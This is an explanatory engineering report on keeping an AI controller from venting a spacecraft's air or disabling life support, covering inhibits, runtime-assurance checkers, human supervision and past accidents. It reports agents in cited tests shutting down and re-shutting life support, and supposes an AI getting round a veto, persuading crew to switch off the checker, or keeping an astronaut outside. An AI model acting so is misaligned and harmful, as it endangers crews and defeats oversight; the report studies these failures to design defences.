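The steps protect the crew only if they stay separate. NASA's *HR-33*, on inadvertent actions, explains that the rule is meant to stop people from scripting or combining "unique and independent" commands so that one action issues several without a check. NASA is referring to commands that switch off backups for functions the crew depend on, but the same reasoning applies to commands that open valves in series.

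### When the operator can do every step itself

NASA defines an operator as any human who commands or interacts with the space system during the mission, including people in control centres. An AI agent running the airlock would do an operator's job but fall outside this definition, so the rule on inadvertent operator actions would protect the crew much less well.

Confirmation steps work because people often do things they didn't intend. An astronaut who reaches for the light switch and hits the vent control will answer "no" when asked to confirm venting the airlock. An AI that wrongly believes the airlock is empty intends to open the valve, so it will answer "yes" every time it is asked. The second stage, in which separate equipment checks whether conditions are safe, could still stop the command.

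Having the AI recheck its own command is not a dependable safeguard. In Habdank's lunar habitat, GPT-5.6 agents usually turned life support back on at least once after a shutdown, but Grok agents almost never did. With an airlock, the AI would have to recheck the command before the valve opened, and those results don't show whether that would work.

A single mistaken belief or malicious message can lead an AI agent to request permission, confirm the request and open three valves within a few seconds. A person would take longer to turn a handle, walk to a panel and enter a code, and a crewmate might notice.

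The existing rules cover inadvertent actions, so they don't stop an astronaut who wants to kill the crew from carrying out all the steps on purpose. To prevent that, space agencies rely on selection, training and the fact that the astronaut would usually die too. An AI has no comparable record, and it may not be at risk from the loss of air. It could also carry out every step deliberately without wishing to harm the crew, because it could be wrong about who is in the airlock.

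It is better to treat the AI as software when counting failures. HR-31 requires builders to allow for software that behaves wrongly as well as software that stops. Under SWE-134, no single software event may start a hazard, and a wrong decision by the AI is a single event however many commands follow from it. IAASS has a similar effect because it assumes that a computer tolerates no failures unless the builder meets a list of conditions, and it requires at least one control on a catastrophic hazard to be independent of the computer. An AI could then help run the vent line but could not open it alone.

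### Why adding barriers can achieve very little

Suppose a vent line has three inhibits, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing open during a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion.

But real barriers share things. They may have the same power supply, the same software or the same technician who fitted them incorrectly. A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several supposedly independent barriers at once. Risk analysts often represent it with a "beta factor", written β, for the share of failures that strike every barrier together. If p is the chance that one barrier fails, the chance that all three fail is roughly

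βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

With p at one in 1,000 and β at 1 per cent, the first term, for shared failures, is one in 100,000 and the second is about one in a billion. Shared failures make the accident about 10,000 times more likely. To reduce the first term to one in a billion, the designers would have to reduce β to one in a million.

The table extends this to different numbers of inhibits. The last column assumes one AI can open them all and has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly deciding to. It leaves out mechanical faults.

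| Inhibits in series | All failures independent | 1% of failures shared | One AI can open them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If 1 per cent of failures are shared, a third inhibit adds little protection and a fourth adds almost none. If one AI controls all the inhibits, adding more doesn't protect against its mistakes, because the AI is a cause of failure they all share. The one-in-1,000 figure is only illustrative, and Habdank's results suggest that it could be far too optimistic if someone were trying to manipulate the AI.

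The solution is to limit how many inhibits the AI can operate. If it can open only one of three valves, a wrong decision and a valve stuck open still leave one valve shut, so the line tolerates two failures. With the same one-in-1,000 figures and no shared causes, the chance of accidental venting is one in a billion. If the AI can open two valves, a wrong decision and one stuck valve let the air out, and the chance rises to one in a million. If it can open all three, a wrong decision alone lets the air out.

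These figures describe an ordinary day, when every inhibit is in place. To prepare for a spacewalk, the crew open valve A by hand and latch the inner hatch, which allows valve B to run. Valve C may then be the last barrier between the airlock and space. The latched hatch still protects the cabin, but the AI could empty the airlock too early. The crew should leave valve A shut until everyone in the airlock is wearing a suit that is holding pressure.

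Adding more AIs would not reliably solve the problem. Three copies of one model voting on each command would have the same training and would probably make many of the same mistakes. HR-31 calls this kind of fault the "most insidious" in conventional software. Every copy meets the same unexpected condition and fails in the same way, so comparing them does not reveal the fault. Models from different companies would be better but could still fail together, since the same attacks worked on both a Grok model and a GPT model in Habdank's tests.

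Human backups can also fail for the same reason as the AI. HR-31 warns that a manual override may be useless if it runs through the same faulty software as the automatic control. An emergency "close vent" button that sends its request to the AI has this problem, which a handle on the valve avoids.

### Mechanical, electrical and software interlocks

Interlocks hold an inhibit in place until certain conditions are met. IAASS wants the inhibits against a hazard to be of different types where possible, and lists mechanical, electrical and software inhibits as options. Each type has different weaknesses, as the table shows for a vent valve.

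| Type | Example | Can check | Typical ways to fail | Could an AI defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | A pin blocks the valve until the inner hatch latches | Position, pressure or force | Jams, wear, a broken part | No, unless a motor can move the pin |
| Electrical | A switch on the hatch latch carries the valve motor's power | Anything a switch or relay can sense | Welded contacts, short circuits, a stuck switch | Only if it can command the relay or a bypass |
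| Software | A program refuses to open the valve unless hatch, pressure and suit data agree | Many conditions at once, including past events | Coding errors, false data, a bad update | Yes, if it can change the program or the data |

Software is the only one of the three that can easily combine suit readings, hatch positions and crew locations, but it is also the easiest to change by mistake. A mechanical pin can't take suit readings into account, but no command can move it. An airlock needs both, with software handling the complicated conditions and hardware preventing the few combinations that would let out the cabin's air.

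Air pressure holds an inward-opening hatch shut, which acts as a mechanical interlock without any added parts. Joints that pressure pushes apart don't have this protection, and an accident in the North Sea shows the danger of designing them without an interlock.

On 5 November 1983, four divers were living at about nine times atmospheric pressure in chambers on the drilling rig Byford Dolphin. They stayed under pressure between dives so that they would need to decompress only once, at the end of the job. A short passage joined the chambers to the diving bell, and a clamp held the joint together. The workers outside were supposed to release the clamp only after the divers had closed the chamber door and the passage was back at normal pressure. One worker released it while the door was still partly open. The pressure in the chambers dropped to one atmosphere in a fraction of a second, killing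 all four divers and one worker and badly injuring another worker.

The official investigation blamed the worker who opened the clamp, but the system had no interlock to stop the clamp from opening under pressure. Its safety depended on two groups of people, on opposite sides of a steel wall, acting in the right order. If pressure in the passage had pushed a locking pin into the clamp, the pin would have prevented the accident no matter who gave the order or why.

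When two spacecraft are docked with the hatches between them open, releasing the latches that hold them together would open both cabins to space. IAASS treats accidental separation as a catastrophic hazard unless the builder proves otherwise. An AI with control of the docking latches could let out the ship's air without opening a vent valve, so those latches need their own inhibits.

### What happened when software replaced the hardware

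The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it moved a metal target into the path of a much more intense electron beam. If the intense beam came on without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. AECL left many of these out of a later model, the Therac-25, and relied on software to check that the parts were in position. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 is known to have given six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result.

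Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents involving the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. In two of them, at a hospital in Texas, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. If the correction came within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software missed it. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which meant little to the operator, who could continue the treatment with a single keypress. NASA addresses the same weakness by requiring two independent actions for an override.

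The last accident involved a faulty prerequisite check. The software added one to a counter each time it ran a set-up routine, and it checked the equipment's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. An operator who pressed the button at that moment could turn on the beam with the equipment in the wrong place.

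The Therac-20's software contained the same error that killed patients treated with the Therac-25 in Texas. On the Therac-20, hardware interlocks shut off the beam, and users saw only blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers.

In its safety analysis before the accidents, AECL had put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, apparently by considering only hardware faults in the computer and assuming that the program was correct. An airlock designer would make the same error by multiplying the failure rates of three valves and leaving out the AI that commands them. After the accidents, AECL added hardware protection, including an independent circuit that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

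Hand-operated hatches protect the space station's crews. A new ship with motorized hatches would lose that protection, much as the Therac-25 lost the Therac-20's hardware interlocks. The ship's designers would have to add physical barriers before giving an AI the controls.

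## Can software veto a dangerous command?

Software can veto a dangerous command if it sits between the AI and the valves, reads its own sensors and is simple enough for engineers to check completely. Unlike a locking pin, it can take into account whether the people in the airlock have sealed their suits. But it can enforce only the rules somebody wrote, and a wrong sensor reading can make it let a dangerous command through.

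In an approach engineers call runtime assurance, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify proposes each command, and a much simpler checker accepts it, rejects it or substitutes a safe one. The checker works the same way no matter who or what proposes the command, so engineers don't have to verify the checker again each time the AI changes.

### Checkers on aircraft and satellites

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

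Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, in this case the pilot, does the ordinary work. A backup controller has a simple manoeuvre ready that engineers have already verified. A monitor predicts whether the system is about to cross a safety limit, and if it is, a switch hands control to the backup. In symbols, the command that reaches the machine is

u = u_p if F(x, u_p) is in S, and u = u_b otherwise,

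where x is the current state, u_p is the proposed command and u_b is the backup command. F(x, u_p) is the state that the proposed command would lead to, and S is the set of safe states.

A state can be unsafe even if it breaks no rule. A car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away hasn't hit it yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. S therefore includes only states from which the backup can keep the system out of danger from then on.

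Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls a fighter jet up to avoid hitting the ground, is designed to wait until the last 1.5 seconds or so, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. But software that checks commands to a vent valve has to do so before the valve moves, because vented air can't be recovered.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar method for controllers that learn by trial and error. A "shield" either gives the controller a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action it chooses. Replacing unsafe actions would suit an existing language model, because it works on a fully trained controller that has no information about the shield.

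A computer builds the shield from a set of rules and a rough model of how the surroundings can behave. The shield allows an action only if the system could still obey the rules afterwards, whatever the surroundings did next. One example is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that lets in up to two litres a second and, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks any command to open the valve if the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another six litres could arrive before the valve can close. This works only while the model is right. If the valve actually let in three litres a second, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed.

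The US Air Force Research Laboratory has tried runtime assurance on satellite software. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-year STARS programme, in which neural networks learned to steer one satellite around another to inspect it. The programme's checker could enforce 14 limits at once, including limits on distance, speed, temperature and battery charge. For most limits, it calculated the smallest change to the network's command that would keep the satellite safe. An airlock checker usually can't adjust commands this way, because a hatch opened slightly less than the AI commanded still lets the air out.

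The STARS team tested the networks and the checker in simulation and then on drones standing in for satellites. The drones stayed on task and within the limits despite real-world disturbances. On processors suitable for spacecraft, most versions of the checker took well under two milliseconds. In a separate test at Georgia Tech, people used a joystick to turn a platform, and the checker stopped them from pointing the platform's sensor in a forbidden direction.

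These tests show that a checker can run fast enough on a spacecraft and can handle several limits together. They are weaker evidence about airlocks, because the mission was hypothetical, nobody's air supply was at risk and the controllers were small neural networks, far simpler than language models. Networks that trained with a checker came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalised them each time it stepped in. An AI controlling an airlock would be especially dangerous if it had learned to rely on its checker and the checker failed, so designers should record every rejected command and investigate if the number rises.

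### Who checks the checker?

The software that checks commands can also fail, an objection Hobbs and colleagues discuss in their tutorial on runtime assurance. Supporters of the Simplex architecture answer it by keeping the switch and the backup simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Others rely on mathematical proof.

Some checkers for AI agents use a language model as the verifier. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), the model reads the policy, the conversation and a record of the user's requests, then judges whether the agent may go ahead. Ordinary code rejects parts of its answer that refer to steps or tools that don't exist. This approach can handle policies that are hard to turn into code, but the verifier reads the same conversation as the agent, so a message that misleads the agent could also mislead the verifier.

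*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short pieces of ordinary code to compare each tool call with a database. An airlock needs this kind of checker because its rules concern a few hatches, valves and people. Engineers can examine every possible case for a simplified airlock.

### An airlock with 64 states

The simplified airlock is described by six yes-or-no questions:

- Is the inner hatch open?
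- Is the outer hatch open?
- Is the equalisation valve, between the cabin and the lock, open?
- Is the depressurisation valve, between the lock and space, open?
- Does the lock hold air?
- Is anyone in the lock without a sealed suit?

Six questions with two possible answers each give 64 possible states. The checker has two safety rules. Under the hatch rule, the two hatches must never be open at the same time. Under the venting rule, the depressurisation valve may be open only if the inner hatch is latched and nobody in the lock is unsuited.

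The hatch rule excludes 16 of the 64 states, and the venting rule excludes another 16. The checker reads the current state from its sensors, computes the state the command would produce, and accepts the command if that state is among the remaining 32. Two hatches and two valves can each change position in any state, so there are 64 × 4, or 256, cases. An engineer could read through all of them in an afternoon, whereas a language model might receive far too many different messages for anyone to read.

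Closing a hatch or valve never breaks either safety rule. An AI could therefore shut everything, leave an astronaut outside and pass every check. To prevent this, the airlock also needs a progress rule, which requires that a suited person outside can always get in.

A computer can test the progress rule by searching for a sequence of permitted commands that brings the astronaut inside. For example, if the lock is full of air and the inner hatch is open, the sequence begins by closing and latching the inner hatch, then opening the depressurisation valve. Once the lock is empty, the outer hatch opens and the astronaut enters. The outer hatch and depressurisation valve then close, the equalisation valve fills the lock, and the inner hatch opens.

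The search fails if someone without a suit is in the lock while it is full of air. The venting rule keeps the air in, the air holds the outer hatch shut, and no command can make the person leave. The best solution is to prevent this by adding a seventh yes-or-no question to the model, whether anyone is outside. While someone is, the inner hatch must stay latched and the lock must stay empty. The model then has 128 states, still few enough to check completely.

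Even so, an AI could keep an astronaut outside while always leaving a permitted way in. It could empty the lock, refill it before the astronaut reached the hatch, and repeat this until the astronaut's oxygen ran out. Emptying a lock the size of Quest's crew lock far enough to open the hatch takes nearly three minutes through an opening of ten square centimetres, so a few repetitions could be fatal.

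The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues build can't enforce a requirement that something happen eventually, because it could always still happen later. They can enforce a requirement with a deadline, such as "the outer hatch opens within five minutes of a request", because after five minutes it has either been met or broken.

A deadline also protects an astronaut if the AI refuses to let them in, as HAL did. A veto can't help then, because there is no command to reject. The airlock would need a request button beside the outer hatch and a backup program that runs the entry sequence if the AI hasn't finished in time. The backup would have to start early enough to meet the deadline, just as the water-tank shield starts blocking commands to open the valve while there is still room in the tank.

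### One bad command

Suppose that everyone is aboard, the airlock is full of air and its inner hatch is open. A crew member without a spacesuit is in the airlock, but the AI has wrongly classified it as empty and decides to vent it to test the valve.

| The AI's command | What the sensors show | The checker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Open the depressurisation valve | The inner hatch is open and someone unsuited is in the lock | Rejects it under the venting rule |
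| Latch the inner hatch | Someone unsuited is in the lock | Accepts it, because it breaks no rule |
| Open the depressurisation valve | The inner hatch is latched and someone unsuited is in the lock | Rejects it under the venting rule |

The checker works correctly all three times, but the crew member ends up less safe. At first, the open hatch and the unsuited person are each enough to block the command. After the AI latches the hatch, only the reading that shows an unsuited person in the lock blocks the command.

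The AI could get around a veto without meaning any harm. If the checker reports that it rejected a vent command because the inner hatch was open, an obvious next step is to latch the hatch and send the command again. Designers should make the AI wait after a rejected vent command until a person has looked inside the airlock.

*The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that, in office-style tasks, checks caught forbidden actions by AI agents in up to 94 per cent of episodes, but after a rejection the agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative within their turn limit. An airlock agent that failed in this way could leave someone outside.

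*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent write a plan before it acts. A program verifies the whole plan against the rules, and if the checker later blocks an action, the plan gives the agent a way to continue. On several benchmarks, agents using SOTERIA completed 1.7 times as many tasks as those using the best alternatives, without breaking the written rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* also finds that checks can raise the success rate, because they stop unnoticed errors that would have ruined the task. For an airlock, a plan would let the checker examine the entire entry sequence before any valve moved. But the plan could become unsafe if someone entered the lock halfway through, so the checker would still have to test each command.

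### Where the checker breaks

If the occupancy sensor wrongly shows that the lock is empty, the checker will accept the third command in the table and the crew member will die. If the sensor has stopped working altogether, the result depends on how the engineers wrote the rule.

*NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on AI agents, has two types of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks an action while some condition is true, so a missing fact lets the action through. For example, "Do not vent while someone unsuited is in the lock" would allow venting if the sensor failed. A "precondition" rule, such as "Vent only after the sensors confirm that nobody unsuited is in the lock", blocks the action until the condition is true, so venting would stay blocked if the sensor failed.

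*NOMOS* takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that it has. An airlock checker should ignore the user's messages too, because a crew member who says the airlock is empty may be wrong.

A separate monitor can spot some faulty sensors. Hobbs and colleagues suggest looking for readings that are out of date or impossible, and for components that have stopped sending a regular "heartbeat" signal. But a motion detector that overlooks an unconscious person passes all these tests. A second sensor of a different kind, such as a camera, would help if the checker treated any disagreement as a sign that someone was there. However, one faulty sensor could then stop the lock from emptying for an astronaut outside, who would need a way to open it by hand.

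Auto GCAS does not intervene if equipment it depends on has failed, which is reasonable when a pilot is flying. An airlock checker that did the same would leave the AI in control with no check on its commands.

A wrong pressure reading could also kill someone. If the lock appears full when it is nearly empty, a returning astronaut may open their helmet. The simplified model makes this worse because it has only two pressures, full and empty, and cannot represent the small amount of air that damaged the hatch on Mir. A real checker would need numerical pressure values, which means more cases to verify.

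Neither the hatch rule nor the venting rule covers the equalisation valve. In eight of the 32 permitted states, that valve is open while the outer hatch or the depressurisation valve is also open, so the cabin's air escapes through the lock. The checker would accept commands leading to all eight, and a verification program would still confirm that the checker followed its rules.

Another rule can exclude those eight states. In two of the remaining 24, the outer hatch is open while an unsuited person is in the lock, so the engineers need yet another rule to exclude those two.

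A checker that rejects every command leading to a forbidden state can block a rescue. Suppose an astronaut's suit tears in the airlock while both the outer hatch and the depressurisation valve are open. The airlock is now in a forbidden state, though no command put it there. Closing either the hatch or the valve would leave the other open, which is also forbidden, so the checker would reject both commands and the astronaut would die. The checker should instead accept any command that removes a danger without adding one. Hobbs and colleagues likewise advise designers to plan for events that push a system out of its safe states.

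The list of states also covers only the equipment in the model, so it would not help if the AI opened a vent in another module or released the latches on a docked capsule.

**Emergency overrides.** After a fire in a small capsule, the crew may need to seal their suits and vent the cabin. The venting rule would forbid this if the air leaves through the airlock, because the inner hatch has to be open. The crew therefore need an override, but an AI that can declare an emergency can use the override to bypass the checker.

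The STARS interface lets a human operator change a limit, give it lower priority or switch it off. On a crewed ship, it would be safer to switch to a second set of rules for emergencies than to have no rules. These could allow venting with the inner hatch open, but only if everyone aboard was wearing a suit that was holding pressure. A crew member would select the emergency rules with a physical key, and the ordinary rules would return after a set time.

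**An AI that persuades the crew.** Pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could switch it off. But one pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn it off if it pulled the aircraft up even once for no reason. A spacecraft crew might likewise switch off the airlock checker after it wrongly blocked several spacewalks. The AI could encourage this truthfully, by pointing out that a sensor had been faulty three times that week. The crew might then switch off the checker when the sensor was right.

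Designers can remove the AI's incentive to get the checker turned off by making the switch that turns it off also disconnect the AI from the valves. If the crew use that switch, they have to work the airlock by hand. The checker should also have its own display by the hatch showing why it blocked a command, so that the crew don't rely on the AI to explain.

### Why air is harder to guard than a door

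Opening a vent is immediately dangerous, so a checker can judge the command by the state it produces. Switching off the machine that removes carbon dioxide has almost no effect for several minutes, so a checker that looked only one step ahead would accept that command, even though leaving the machine off long enough would kill the crew.

Four people who each breathe out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day produce four kilograms, or about 91 moles. In a sealed cabin of 90 cubic metres at 20 °C, the ideal gas law gives the daily rise in carbon dioxide pressure as

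nRT/V = 91 × 8.31 × 293 / 90 ≈ 2,460 pascals,

or about 2.5 kilopascals. That is roughly 0.1 kilopascals an hour.

The table shows how long the crew would have before reaching various exposure limits if the cabin started at 0.27 kilopascals. The workplace figures come from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which gives them as percentages of air at sea level.

| Exposure limit | Carbon dioxide pressure | Time after removal stops |
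|---|---|---|
| NASA's limit for a one-hour average in normal spaceflight | 0.40 kPa | 1.3 hours |
| US workplace limit for a full shift (0.5%) | 0.51 kPa | 2.3 hours |
| US workplace limit for 15 minutes (3%) | 3.0 kPa | 27 hours |
| US threshold for immediate danger to life or health (4%) | 4.1 kPa | 37 hours |

The limits differ by a factor of ten because NASA's is for people who breathe the same air day and night for months, while the highest is meant for evacuating a building. A spacecraft's crew can't leave, so a checker should aim for NASA's limit and treat reaching the workplace limits as a sign of an emergency.

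The times assume that fans keep the air well mixed. In weightlessness, warm breath doesn't rise away from a sleeping person's face, so switching off a fan could let carbon dioxide build up around them while a sensor across the cabin still showed normal levels.

Gas limits should also be set as partial pressures, because the same percentage of oxygen provides less oxygen when cabin pressure falls. A checker that required at least 19 per cent oxygen would accept a cabin at 55 kilopascals with only about 10.5 kilopascals of oxygen, half the amount in air at sea level.

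Restarting the carbon dioxide removal machine doesn't end the danger at once. With four people aboard, a machine that can remove the gas as fast as six people produce it would clear the excess half as fast as it built up. After 27 hours without removal, the air would take another 54 hours to recover. Many real machines would be quicker because they remove more carbon dioxide when the air contains more, but the crew would still be breathing bad air long after the AI had corrected its mistake.

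### Turning the air back on

An AI may have good reasons to stop the machine briefly, such as saving power during an eclipse. A timed permission lets the AI switch it off for up to 30 minutes, which adds only about 0.05 kilopascals of carbon dioxide. A timer that the AI can't change then switches the machine back on.

The AI could get around the timer by asking for another 30 minutes whenever it ran out, so the permission also needs a daily limit. A limit of one hour a day would keep the rise to about 0.1 kilopascals, even if the machine removed nothing extra between those periods.

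Timers protect only against the commands they cover. An AI could leave the machine running but cut off its cooling or close its air inlet. A limit on the gas itself protects against all of these, because it depends on what is in the air, whichever command changed it. It also works regardless of why the AI acted, even if no message had yet named the equipment, as in most of Habdank's shutdowns.

The backup has to act before carbon dioxide reaches the limit. If restarting the machine takes an hour, carbon dioxide will rise by another 0.1 kilopascals in that time. To stay below 0.51 kilopascals, the backup must restart the machine at about 0.40.

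The backup should keep control of the machine after starting it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between "unlatched" backups, which return control as soon as the system is safe again, and "latched" ones, which wait for a separate condition. With an unlatched backup, an AI could switch the machine off as soon as the air improved, leaving the crew close to the limit for weeks. This risk is realistic, since more than half of Habdank's agents that restored life support later shut it down again. A latched backup would keep the machine on until a crew member had found out what went wrong and pressed a reset button.

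The backup also needs equipment that the AI can't reach, including its own sensors, power supply and controls for the valves and fans. A battery-powered fan and a canister of chemicals that absorb carbon dioxide would give some protection even if the main machine broke.

False alarms matter less here than with a hatch, because running the machine unnecessarily only wastes some power, while opening or closing a hatch at the wrong time can kill someone. Engineers can therefore set the backup to act early. Fire is an exception, because the crew need the ventilation off, and a backup that restarted the fans would feed the flames. The fire alarm must be able to block the backup temporarily, but an AI that could trigger the alarm could then also stop the crew's ventilation.

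Hobbs and colleagues advise against using runtime assurance when a simple controller can do the job, because a checker adds cost, complexity and more parts that can fail or be attacked. Simple controllers already run carbon dioxide removal on the space station. A ship's designers could let one run the system and have the AI choose only from a list of settings that all keep the air safe. The AI could then save power at night or prepare for an extra visitor, but it would have no command to turn off carbon dioxide removal.

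## Can a human supervisor catch a bad command in time?

A person can reliably stop a bad command only if the system holds it until they approve it. Once a large valve is open to space, the crew may have less than a minute to notice, understand the problem and close the valve. Rising carbon dioxide gives them hours, but people often miss the errors of a machine that is usually right.

### Approval, veto and takeover

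With approval before action, the AI proposes a command and waits for a person to agree before carrying it out. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". With a veto, the AI announces a command and carries it out unless a person objects, which puts the human "on the loop". With takeover after failure, the AI works unattended and a person takes over only after something goes wrong.

The safer default when nobody answers depends on the command. Suppose the AI issues a command to vent the airlock while a crew member is inside without a suit and everyone else is asleep. The air stays in if the command needs approval, but escapes when the countdown ends if the crew can only veto it. Requiring approval is more dangerous for an astronaut waiting outside with a leaking suit, who stays in vacuum if nobody approves the command to let them in. Approval therefore suits commands that let air out,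 but a command to let a returning astronaut in should go ahead unless a person or the command checker stops it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automation by what it leaves the pilot to do. "Assistive" automation helps the pilot with a task. "Supervised" automation performs the task while the pilot watches, ready to take over. "Alternative" automation needs no watching, though the pilot can still do the task. With "autonomous" automation, the pilot has no means of doing the task, so the automation must handle every operating condition. By that definition, an AI has autonomous control of a vent valve if the crew have no means of operating the valve themselves, even if they monitor it closely.

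### How long does a supervisor have?

Someone who takes over after a bad command succeeds only if

t_signal + t_notice + t_decide + t_act < t_effect.

A human supervisor can catch a bad command in time only if the total time for signals to travel and for the person to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it is shorter than the time from the command to irreversible harm. NASA lists "time-to-effect" analyses among the safety evidence for human-rating.

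Suppose a crew member notices an alarm after five seconds, takes ten to understand it and needs another ten to reach a handle. If a vent of 100 square centimetres has opened in a cabin of 100 cubic metres, the cabin will have lost about 39 per cent of its air by then. The remaining air is about as thin as on a 4,000-metre mountain, which is survivable. If the same vent opens in a lock the size of Quest's crew lock, the pressure falls to 6.3 kilopascals in about eight seconds, while the crew member is still working out what the alarm means.

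A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so the quickest exchange with Earth takes about 2.6 seconds. That delay alone would be tolerable, but controllers also need time to understand the readings, and a ship behind the Moon has no contact without a relay satellite. A signal to Mars takes 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions, so a round trip takes 6 to 45 minutes. According to Texas A&M Engineering, crews on the way to Mars will sometimes have no contact for days or weeks.

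| What goes wrong | Time before serious danger | Could the crew stop it after it starts? | Could mission control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100 cm² vent opens in a 100 m³ cabin | Under a minute | Only with a handle close by | Barely from the Moon, never from Mars |
| A 1 cm² vent opens in the same cabin | Over an hour | Yes, if they find it | Yes from the Moon, doubtful from Mars |
| Carbon dioxide removal stops | Hours | Yes, if they notice | Yes from the Moon, usually from Mars |
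| The lock stays empty while an astronaut waits in a leaking suit | Minutes | Yes, if they can fill it by hand | Perhaps from the Moon, not from Mars |

The second row is doubtful because the cabin would lose about 41 per cent of its air in the 45 minutes a signal takes to travel to Mars and back when the planet is farthest from Earth.

Distance from Earth matters less when a command can safely wait. Controllers on Earth could check the plan for a spacewalk near Mars and approve venting the airlock hours ahead. But their readings would be up to 22 minutes old, and their approval would take as long to travel back. Someone could enter the airlock in that time, so a crew member would still have to look inside before the valve opened.

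### Why people miss the errors of reliable machines

Psychologists call it complacency when people stop checking automation that seems to work, and automation bias when they accept its output instead of looking for their own evidence. Automation bias causes errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow the machine when it is wrong.

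Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment on complacency in 1993. Volunteers flew a simple simulator, managed its fuel and watched an automatic engine monitor that sometimes missed faults. The volunteers caught about 33 per cent of the missed faults when the monitor's reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82 per cent when it kept changing between high and low. People who only had to watch the engines did much better, so divided attention was a large part of the problem.

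Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in 1999 with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Students with no automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of events, compared with 59 per cent for students whose aid gave no alert for those events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they could see correct instruments that they had learned to trust.

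Students in a simulator risk nothing, so these rates may not carry over to astronauts. But training does not remove the effect. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues put experienced airline pilots in a simulator in 1998 and gave them a false engine-fire message that their other instruments contradicted. The pilots shut down the engine anyway, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

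These experiments used warning lights and short messages. A language model can also give a fluent reason for its request, and a crew might find a well-argued mistake harder to reject. An AI that has cycled an airlock correctly 200 times gives its supervisors little reason to study the 201st request, and a more reliable AI would give them even less. The FAA warns that pilots who routinely rely on automation may lose the skill to do a task themselves when the automation stops working. Automation can also lighten pilots' work in normal flight and add to it during a failure, when they have the least time.

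### Eight minutes on Helios 522

On 14 August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca, Cyprus, for Athens. According to the Greek accident investigators, engineers had tested the cabin for leaks the night before and left the pressurisation selector on manual. The pilots missed the setting in their checks, so the cabin did not pressurise as the aircraft climbed.

A horn sounded at about 12,000 feet to warn the pilots. On the ground, the same horn signalled that an aircraft was not correctly set up for take-off, and the pilots mistook it for that warning. They then got a second alert because the thin air was no longer cooling the electronic equipment properly. They radioed the airline about both. They made their last transmission nearly eight minutes after the horn started, and lack of oxygen then left them unable to act.

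The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens and circled. A flight attendant entered the cockpit shortly before the first engine ran out of fuel, too late to save the aircraft. It crashed nearly three hours after take-off, killing all 121 people on board.

The pilots had far more time than a large vent valve would leave a crew. They could have put on their masks in seconds, but they were working on the wrong problem, and the thinning air was impairing their thinking. An airlock alarm should therefore have its own sound and a worded warning, such as "cabin pressure falling", with an instruction to put on oxygen before investigating.

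The autopilot also worked as designed throughout. It kept the aircraft flying, but it had no way to detect that the crew were unconscious or to descend to breathable air.

### Testing an assistant for life-support failures

Daniel Selva, an aerospace engineer at Texas A&M University, and his colleagues have tested whether software can help a crew find and fix such failures on their own. Their assistant, Daphne-AT, reads life-support data, detects readings outside the normal range, suggests causes and shows the procedure for fixing them, which the crew carries out.

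In the laboratory trial, 12 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, aged about 25 on average, faced five failures in each of two sessions and had Daphne-AT in only one session (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022, *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*).

| Average result | Without Daphne-AT | With Daphne-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved, out of five | 2.7 | 4.1 |
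| Mental workload, out of 100 | 66 | 46 |
| Rating of own awareness of the situation | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The first two differences are statistically convincing and the third is borderline. Even with help, the participants left nearly one failure in five unresolved.

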